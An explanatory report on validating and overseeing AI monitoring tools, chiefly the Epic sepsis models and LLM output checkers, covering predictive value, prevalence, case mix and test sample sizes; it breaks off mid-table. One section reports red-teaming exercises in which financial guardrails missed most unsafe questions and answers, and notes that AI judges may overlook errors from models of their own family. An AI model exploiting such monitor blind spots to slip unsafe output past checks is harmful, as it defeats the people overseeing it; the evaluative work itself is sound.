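# Local validation and human oversight of AI monitoring tools in healthcare, law, finance and emergency services

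## What deployers are asked to do, and with which tools

Local validation means measuring how well an AI tool performs on an organisation's own cases and for its own purpose. Human oversight is review by a person who can understand, change or reject the tool's output. Developers, regulators and professional bodies ask hospitals, banks, law firms and emergency dispatch centres to arrange both before the tool's output affects anyone.

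The Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems builds into its electronic medical records software, is a widely used example of such a tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment with fluids and antibiotics is associated with lower mortality. The model's second version computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score passes a level the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give Epic's own count of 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025 and advise any hospital that adopts it to run a local validation study.

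Epic is the developer here, the organisation that builds or sells the tool, and the hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. Epic knows how it built the model, but the hospital influences much of the tool's behaviour because it has the patients and the staff who answer the alerts, and it sets the alert level.

A hospital can also run the model without letting its scores affect care. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the model at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, while it ran in "silent" mode, producing scores that no clinical team saw. Running a model this way is only logging. Active use begins when the output can change what happens to a case, by alerting, blocking, ranking or deciding.

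### Tools that check other AIs

A monitoring tool is software that screens a stream of cases, such as patients, card payments or emergency calls, and flags some of them. A monitoring tool that screens another AI's answers is an output checker, often called a guardrail. Deployers want output checkers largely because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the available evidence does not support.

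Output checkers work in different ways. Granite Guardian, a family of models from IBM, takes text and a written criterion and returns yes or no. One of IBM's examples pairs a short document about an Andy Warhol film with an answer that misdates the film's first screening by four decades. The checker compares the two and returns "yes", meaning it found a risk.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) describes a detector that uses an LLM's probabilities rather than the wording of its answer. An LLM writes one fragment of text at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next fragment. The detector takes the 20 highest probabilities at each step and looks for patterns of uncertainty over the course of the answer.

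Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained LingSante MedGuard to check medical answers by verifying calculations and looking up evidence (*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*). In one of their cases, an answer recommends a statin and cites a US guideline, but the patient's cholesterol is too high for that guideline to apply. The drug may still be right, but the stated basis for it is wrong, and a general filter for harmful language would not flag the error.

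### Counting the errors

Most monitoring tools produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the tool raises a flag. Tuttle and colleagues used 25, the value Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They had 31,951 hospital stays, with sepsis in 3.3% of them. Scaled down to 1,000 stays and rounded, their results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 120 | 140 |
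| Not flagged | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 33 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the tool flags, here 20 of 33, or 62% in the unrounded data. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the tool does not flag, here 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, here 20 of 140, or 14.5% before rounding. This means there are about six false alerts for every true one.

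A clinician at the bedside mostly experiences the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If half of all patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 83%. The share of unsafe answers in a test likewise affects an output checker's published score. Li and colleagues built their main test from 7,294 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, so half the answers were unsafe. Their largest model reached a mean F1 of 87.4% on the benchmark (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value). A clinic whose chatbot gives one unsafe answer in a hundred cannot work out from that figure what share of the checker's flags will be correct.

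Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. No setting is correct everywhere, and the same threshold may perform differently at different sites. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37.

A tool is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them develop the condition. Epic's score runs from 0 to 100 like a percentage, but it is not a probability, so a hospital that wants to know what a score of 40 means has to count how many of its own patients with that score developed the condition.

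Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises how well a score separates true cases from the rest across all thresholds. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At Tufts, the AUC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, using its highest relevant score. When they instead took a reading every hour and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Both methods are valid, but a deployer should find out which one a brochure uses.

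### What the cautions ask for

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, tested 71 LLMs on medical exam questions and found that their knowledge was very uneven. The model ranked 12th overall beat the top-ranked one on communication skills by nearly a standard deviation. They recommend "local, workflow-specific validation and continuous monitoring" before any real-world use, along with human oversight. The advice follows from the finding, since an overall rank is a poor guide to one clinic's task. But they do not say how many cases the clinic should test, what result would be good enough, or who should decide.

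Li and colleagues set three conditions for deploying LingSante MedGuard: "context-appropriate validation", maintenance of the evidence and rules the tool relies on, and escalation to a human for cases beyond its supported scope. The third is difficult to apply because the tool has only two labels, Safe and Unsafe, and Unsafe also covers cases where missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved. Someone therefore has to read the tool's written reasons to tell a dangerous answer from one it could not assess.

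IBM's scope of use for Granite Guardian is narrower and more concrete. Deployers must use the models only in the prescribed yes/no mode. IBM trained and tested the models only on English, and it says custom risk definitions "require testing". A bank that writes its own criterion for unlicensed investment advice, for example, would need to test it. IBM does not describe the testing, and its scope statement mentions neither a sector nor a human reviewer.

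Research on hallucination detectors uses similar wording. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) disclaims readiness for safety-critical settings "without additional validation", with good reason, since it reports limited robustness when the detector moves from one dataset to another. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, recommends "task-specific validation and human review" and warns against treating its scores as a safety certificate. The detector in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) is meant to flag claims for a person to review, not to certify an answer as true.

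"Local", "task-specific" and "context-appropriate" differ slightly in meaning, and using them loosely gives deployers some latitude in interpreting what validation is required. A vendor's test on a public set of medical questions is arguably task-specific, but it is not local because it includes none of the deployer's own cases.

Tests in the right field help deployers choose a tool. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, LLMs judging the answers reached an F1 of only 0.169 at finding problems, while a detector built on clinically grounded features reached 0.717 for hallucinations. These results give a counselling service good reason to prefer the feature-based detector, but they don't show how it performs on the service's own clients' conversations.

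The same study put individual human annotators at 0.536, which is a problem for the other half of the demand, human oversight. Most of these cautions treat human review as a safeguard that works once it is in place. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, instead classes it as a control that needs its own testing, because automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should count against it), workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. That seems right, and it asks considerably more of deployers, who then have to validate both the tool and the people checking it.

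The cautions are vague partly for a good reason. The right pass mark depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and a research team cannot know that for a hospital it has never seen. Vague cautions are also easy to write, since asking for further validation does not commit the writer to anything.

### Why the line falls at active use

A monitoring tool's errors can reach patients or customers once it is in active use, but not while its output is only logged. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates monitoring from intervention. Overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to justify stepping in. A tool that blocks or rewrites an answer automatically intervenes without an overseer making that judgment.

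When an output checker misses a false answer, users may trust the answer more because it passed a check. Flagging a correct answer can also do harm, by keeping useful information from someone who needs it.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested their own company's product to see whether a checker can avoid this trade-off by repairing answers instead of blocking them. An AI evaluator scored 4,276 LLM outputs on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency, and 426 fell below the pass mark. The researchers tried several ways of fixing those 426. In self-repair, the original model received the evaluator's feedback and rewrote its answer up to three times. This brought 60.3% of the 426 up to standard and left 169 still failing.

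Of those 169, 21 had become worse, which gives the paper's "regression rate" of 12.4%. Those 21 are about 5% of the 426 outputs sent for repair, so the 12.4% should not be read as the share of all corrections that backfired. The 5% also calls for caution, because it covers only outputs that failed in the end and because the same AI evaluator guided the repairs and judged the results. Verma and colleagues call for a study comparing the evaluator's scores with expert human judgment.

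Their other repair method had a separate, safety-tuned model rewrite the failing answer. It brought 96.9% of outputs up to standard, but a second AI judge rated the rewritten answers 22.3% less useful than the originals, based on how specific, complete and actionable they were. A medical answer that no longer states the dose might well pass a safety check without helping the patient. The researchers nonetheless recommend this method for high-stakes domains. Only 27 of the 426 outputs came from healthcare, and none of the six domains tested was emergency services, so a hospital or dispatch centre would have to rely mainly on its own trial.

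The boundary of active use is less clear than the definition suggests, because a deployer can cross it without anyone deciding to. If a call centre only logs its tool's flags, but a supervisor reads the log each Monday to decide which calls to reopen, the tool is already ranking cases and is in active use.

### Why these four sectors

Software errors in healthcare, law, finance and emergency services are harder to correct than most because there is often little or no time to do it. When the sepsis model at Tufts correctly flagged a case, the median time from the flag to the onset of sepsis was two hours. If a dispatcher ranks a cardiac arrest below a sprained ankle, the lost minutes cannot be recovered. Finance is the weakest example, since a bank can release a payment it froze by mistake, though the customer may have lost a house purchase in the meantime.

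In these fields, an identifiable professional or institution is also responsible for the decision. Li and colleagues state that their checker "does not replace qualified clinical judgment or professional responsibility", and a doctor who made an error by following it would still have to explain the treatment. Further duties come from sector law, companies' usage policies, and warnings such as the one OpenAI attaches to Whisper, its speech-recognition model.

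The people affected by a tool's mistake are unlikely to notice it. A patient does not see the sepsis score, and a caller to an emergency line does not know that software has ranked the call. Law is a partial exception, because an opposing lawyer or a judge can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. The client whose lawyer relied on the tool usually learns of the mistake after the judge or opposing lawyer does.

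## Why a tool's accuracy changes from one setting to another

A hospital or bank that buys a monitoring tool usually receives performance figures measured somewhere else. Those figures can mislead even when they are correct, because with the same sensitivity and specificity, a larger share of alarms are false where the condition is rarer. Sensitivity and specificity can also change, because the new site has different patients or customers, keeps records differently or counts cases differently.

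### What prevalence does to a flag

Positive predictive value is the share of a tool's flags that are correct. Suppose the tool screens N cases and a share p of them have the condition. It correctly flags sensitivity × p × N cases. The other (1 − p) × N cases don't have the condition, and the tool wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and gives the formula stated earlier.

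Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which most buyers would consider accurate. Over 100,000 cases it performs like this:

| Prevalence | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

When a condition becomes a hundred times rarer, the number of correct flags also falls a hundredfold, but the number of false flags barely changes because most cases were already free of the condition.

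The same result is easier to carry around in the form of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

For this tool the multiplier is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. At a prevalence of 10%, it turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. At 0.1%, it turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 55. To reach 2 to 1 at that prevalence, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 unaffected cases, instead of one in 20.

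The same arithmetic applies to output checkers, often at much lower prevalence. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, imagine a guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries in a system where one query in 10,000 is malicious. Even if the guardrail catches every malicious query, it blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one.

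The reasoning above depends on the multiplier staying the same when the tool moves to a new setting, and the history of the Epic Sepsis Model gives good reason to doubt that it does.

### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. This means that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scored the sepsis patient higher 63% of the time.

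Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, and 843 of those involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its specificity 83%, and the formula gives:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.12

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from about 7% to 12%. Staff would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case if they had instead reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

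Epic disputed the conclusions. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh objected that billing practices vary between hospitals, and that a model built to predict the sepsis clinicians recognise is a poor guide to the cases they miss.

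In a statement that TechTarget printed, Epic also said the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before going live, and had chosen a threshold that "casts a wide net". The complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives 6 as the hospital's own working threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The argument about tuning is better, but it implies that the model needs local work before anyone can rely on it.

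Epic also said the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers cited the same number as a criticism. Those patients, who had not received timely antibiotics, made up only 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each of them. An accuracy study doesn't measure how much work an alert creates or how much an earlier warning helps, so it can't show whether identifying these patients justifies that many alerts.

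This dispute is now mostly over. In 2022, Epic released a revised model trained on Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. A company spokesperson called it the best definition for the purpose in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report.

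The same researchers ran the original model in the background at four health systems while the new one produced the alerts. Using the Sepsis-3 definition at every site, they measured AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. Those values span almost the whole gap between Michigan's 0.63 and the top of Epic's range. Because the definition of sepsis was the same everywhere, something about the hospitals must explain the spread.

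### Case mix

One explanation is the mix of patients a hospital treats. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original model that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be difficult to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. For example, a racing heart is a much more useful sign of sepsis in someone who came in with a broken wrist than in someone on a cancer ward.

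This complicates the lesson about prevalence. A higher prevalence raises the positive predictive value if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but the hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients, and that lowers specificity. The results for the revised model at the four health systems show both effects. Wong and colleagues set a separate threshold at each site so that sensitivity was always 60%:

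| Health system | Prevalence of sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, as at Michigan, a large referral centre. The model wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan but 4% at MetroHealth. MetroHealth's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was therefore 20%. With Michigan's false-alarm rate, it would have been about 6%. The researchers suspect that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches the hospital, and MetroHealth and Emory had more cases that began in the emergency department.

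Case mix also affects accuracy within a single organisation. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues applied a sepsis model with the same threshold to patients of all ages. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), yet only 13.7% of flags were correct in the older group, compared with 22.9% in the younger group. The model wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

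The choice of which patients to count can change a tool's measured accuracy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including many patients who are clearly at low risk makes it easier to separate those with sepsis from those without. A hospital that wants alerts on its wards should therefore ask how accurate the model is for ward patients.

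### Recording habits and definitions

A monitoring tool can use only the data that staff and machines have already recorded. The revised Epic model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is not yet available. Epic recommends disregarding those early scores, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that window, so the published accuracy figures do not cover them. The exclusions removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and run the test, so the same software leaves a much larger blind spot at one site than at another.

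Moving a model also means matching its inputs to the local record. At Mass General Brigham, the researchers mapped each input to its local equivalent and treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as room air. That assumption is sensible if nurses leave the field empty when a patient needs no extra oxygen, but not at a hospital where a blank means that nobody has filled in the form.

The definition of the outcome can change the measured accuracy even when the patients and scores stay the same. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions that US hospitals already use. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is the basis for hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event is a CDC definition for public health surveillance. The researchers set the threshold to balance sensitivity and specificity:

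| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model performs best on SEP-1 when judged by AUC, but best on Sepsis-3 when judged by the share of alerts that are correct. Much of this difference comes from prevalence, since fewer than half as many encounters met the SEP-1 definition as met Sepsis-3. The median warning time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 but 1.4 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event, because the definitions place the onset of sepsis at different times. None of the three definitions is the true one, so a quality manager who reports to Medicare and a doctor who wants to treat patients sooner may reasonably choose different ones, which will give them different results for the same tool.

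### Scores that follow the staff's suspicion

A tool can also be accurate because it picks up signs that clinicians have already noticed the problem. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order may predict sepsis accurately without giving the doctor any new information.

Another Michigan team tested for this effect by judging the original model on progressively narrower sets of predictions, as reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024). The model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the team included predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. That fell to 62% when the team used only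 predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the standard test for infection in the blood. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, "perhaps unintentionally".

A tool that relies on clinicians' orders can look good in a test on past records, which is a problem for local validation. Its accuracy also depends on local custom. If nurses at one hospital send blood cultures early and often, an order there means something different from an order at a hospital where only a senior doctor requests one.

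The revised model seems much less dependent on such signals. At the four health systems, Wong and colleagues tested it using only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, under the Sepsis-3 definition, removing scores that followed a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics made no difference, but removing those that followed the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. A hospital where doctors order lactate tests routinely might want to repeat the lactate check.

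Some of the variation in accuracy between settings comes from how the condition is defined, and no change to the model will remove it. To count a patient as having sepsis under Sepsis-3, Wong and colleagues required both a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. They therefore counted a patient whose sepsis went untreated as not having sepsis. If a tool flagged that patient, the alert would be scored as a false alarm, while a tool that missed the patient would be scored as correct.

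### How well a model can travel

Models can still work well in new settings. In tests by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, the revised Epic model did about as well as Epic had reported, or better at some sites. Hospitals in both studies had first retrained the model on their own past patients, which probably helped. Tufts used the general version and still measured an AUC of 0.86 per stay. No study has yet compared the retrained and general versions on the same patients, so the size of the benefit from retraining is uncertain.

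Sepsis Watch is a stronger test because nobody retrained it before trying it elsewhere. Duke University built the model from its own hospital records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues ran it on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Summa is in a different state from Duke and is a different kind of hospital system, and the visits took place during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021. The model's AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites, compared with 0.882 and 0.943 in two tests at Duke.

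By that measure the model travelled very well. The number of useful alerts was less consistent:

| Emergency department | AUC | Sensitivity when 20% of flags are correct | Correct flags when sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76.2% | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 61.2% | 20.1% |
| Green | 0.960 | 27.0% | 16.3% |

Green, an emergency department with no hospital attached, had the highest AUC but the worst results on both practical measures. If all four departments had required one alert in five to be correct, the model would have caught three-quarters of the sepsis cases at Akron City and about a quarter at Green. Sepsis was probably rarer at Green, which would produce this pattern. A manager who saw only the AUCs would have expected the model to do best at Green.

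The Summa test also had some advantages that an ordinary buyer may lack. Most of the researchers worked at Duke, so the model's developers were closely involved in setting it up. They also kept the sepsis definition they had developed earlier, which removed one of the main reasons Epic and Michigan had disagreed. Valan and colleagues advised hospitals to settle on a threshold only after a silent trial with front-line clinicians.

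By contrast, *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a model used in two emergency departments of a children's health system performed worse than its vendor had reported. Its alerts interrupted the nurse and prompted a quick team discussion of the patient. The paper cites local workflows, documentation patterns and patient populations as reasons why published figures are hard to generalise. Only about 0.3% of visits involved sepsis. At that prevalence, only about one in 20 alerts would be correct even for the tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

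Care nonetheless got faster after the alerts began. Children with sepsis received their first large dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The time to first antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline statistically significant change. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, but with so few deaths the difference could easily be chance. The study compared one period with another without a parallel control group, so something else may have caused the changes. The huddle may also explain much of the improvement, since even a mediocre alert can help if it gets experienced people to look at the right child.

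A hospital therefore cannot tell from a tool's accuracy alone whether it benefits patients. A good result also may not last. In the study of 24 hospitals, sepsis alerts rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, even though there were fewer patients.

### The same problem in output checkers

All of these difficulties can arise when a deployer moves a guardrail from general conversation to a specialist field. Gehrmann and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial data company Bloomberg, tested four guardrails (Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma) on questions and answers from four exercises in which trained participants tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three annotators labelled most of the 10,400 questions and 7,340 answers as safe or unsafe. The unsafe categories included leaks of confidential information, market manipulation and investment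 advice that the system should not give.

With their standard settings, the guardrails caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe questions and 1% to 12% of the unsafe answers. Almost all of them missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a popular stock fund. None flagged a request for documents showing how to keep a compliance failure out of a quarterly disclosure.

Much of this is a difference in definition. The guardrails' developers had trained them to find violence, hate and criminal planning, and a polite question about a share price is none of those. But the guardrails also did poorly in the one category that closely matched their training, which the researchers call "social media headline risk". On F1, the order of the three guardrails with published scores was completely reversed:

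| Guardrail | F1 on its developer's own test | F1 on headline risk in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.58 |

A bank that chose the guardrail with the highest published score would have chosen the worst of the three. The comparison is imperfect because the developers' tests cover somewhat different categories, but the researchers looked at individual examples and concluded that this difference explained little of the drop.

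Prevalence affects these results as well. Llama Guard 3 was right in 91% of its flags on questions but only 47% of its flags on answers, mainly because 57% of the questions in the test were unsafe, compared with 11% of the answers. In both cases, a flag multiplied the odds that the text was unsafe by between 7 and 8. However, the guardrail caught a smaller share of the unsafe answers (12%) than of the unsafe questions (22%).

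The researchers also tried adding the financial categories to each guardrail's instructions. ShieldGemma then caught 35% of the unsafe questions, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32.8% of a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions that subject experts had written to be harmless. Because it flagged harmless questions almost as often as unsafe ones, its flags would be close to worthless in daily use. Llama Guard 3 caught hardly any more than before, while its false alarms on the business questions rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. New instructions probably could not replace the categories the guardrails had learned in training. All four guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may adapt better, but a bank would have to run a similar test to find out.

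In healthcare, developers often use a general LLM to grade another model's answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such AI judges. In 13 studies that reported how often the judge agreed with human experts, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking statements in a hospital summary, than on subjective ones such as rating mental health counselling.

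Raw agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is when most answers deserve the same grade. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In ten studies, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. The judge with the lowest kappa agreed with the experts 80% of the time, but they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

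As with sepsis, a judge's measured accuracy depends on the human standard it is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Small changes in the material can also affect accuracy. Another judge's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it had to validate. The review also warns that a judge may overlook errors made by a model from its own family, because both can have the same gaps in knowledge. A clinic that replaces its chatbot but keeps the same checker has therefore changed the setting, even though its patients and their questions are the same.

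Some evidence also suggests that the same models are less stable in one professional field than in another. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 LLMs ethical dilemmas and varied the wording, for example by asking whether someone "should" or "should not" take an action. A consistent model would judge the action the same way under either wording. They measured the largest swing in each model's apparent support for the action across four phrasings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average swing was 0.63 to 0.65 in financial and business scenarios and 0.36 in medical ones.

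Elkins and Chun call this difference exploratory, since they used only two scenarios per field, and two of their four phrasings changed more than the word "not". They also tested opinions on dilemmas, not the detection of unsafe answers. Still, a compliance team that uses an LLM as a checker could easily ask it to judge the same answer using both "this complies with the rule" and "this does not comply", and count how often the verdict changes.

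## Testing a tool on the deployer's own past cases

A deployer can learn a lot before launch by running the tool on its own closed cases and comparing the flags with what turned out to be true. Researchers call this retrospective validation. It costs less than a live test and puts nobody at risk. *ESR Essentials*, practice advice from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends this for radiology departments even when a tool has a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European legal requirements. The test images should reflect the department's own scanning methods and patients, and the developer should not have used them to build the tool.

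Hospitals can find many frameworks for evaluating clinical AI, but little practical help with testing a tool. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks, most of them meant for research studies. Only 15.9% covered measures such as predictive values or calibration, and 11.4% combined rigorous methods with validation that matched the intended use. The basic steps for testing a tool are nonetheless well established.

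### Defining the question and drawing the cases

An emergency dispatch centre considering software that flags suspected cardiac arrests during calls has to write down what the software is for before running it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for heart-disease tools, lists the target population, setting, decision, timing, comparator and possible actions as things to specify. The centre might write that the software covers all calls about adults, that it must flag an arrest within the first minute, and that a flag prompts the dispatcher to ask again about breathing and begin CPR instructions. The comparator is dispatchers working without the software. Timing is especially important because software that takes three minutes to recognise an arrest may have an excellent AUC and still flag only arrests the dispatcher has already recognised.

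The centre also has to decide which cases count as cardiac arrests. It could use the arrests ambulance crews found on arrival, the calls dispatchers coded as arrests, or the diagnoses hospitals made later. The crews' findings are probably the best choice, although a patient who collapses after the call ends would then count as an arrest the software missed.

Next, the centre should select consecutive calls, such as every call over six months. A hand-picked set of obvious arrests and obvious non-arrests makes any tool look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out the seizures, the drunk patients and the callers who cannot describe what they see. This is called spectrum bias. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* advises researchers who start with selected cases to follow up with a more realistic study. Consecutive calls also preserve the true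 proportion of arrests, which the centre needs to work out what share of flags will be correct.

The calls used for testing should be recent. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tuned the AI on data from eight years before the live test. Human readers had changed their habits since then, and a change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the rate at which women were called back for further tests. The software should also receive only what it would have had at the time of the call, which here is the first minute of audio rather than the whole recording.

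People who know the field then label each case without seeing the tool's output. A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave illustrates why. An expert lawyer read 1,000 documents from an opioid archive and marked 73 as responsive, meaning they met the study's test for documents a party would have to hand over. The researchers then showed him an AI's reasoning for documents he had rejected. He changed 10 of them to responsive and 6 more to borderline, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*. Either he had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or the AI's fluent reasoning led him to change some labels wrongly. Nobody knows which, because no second expert checked the documents.

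Expert labels contain errors, and an expert who sees the tool's answer tends to move towards it, which raises the tool's measured accuracy. Having two experts label each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces labelling errors and shows how often competent people differ.

### How many cases are enough

Only true cases provide information about sensitivity. The number a test needs is:

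n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the sensitivity the deployer expects, d is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the centre needs about 139 cardiac arrests (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05²). If 2% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, it must collect about 6,950 calls (139 ÷ 0.02).

| Margin of error at 90% sensitivity | True cases needed | All cases at 2% prevalence | All cases at 0.1% prevalence |
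|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 1,750 | 35,000 |
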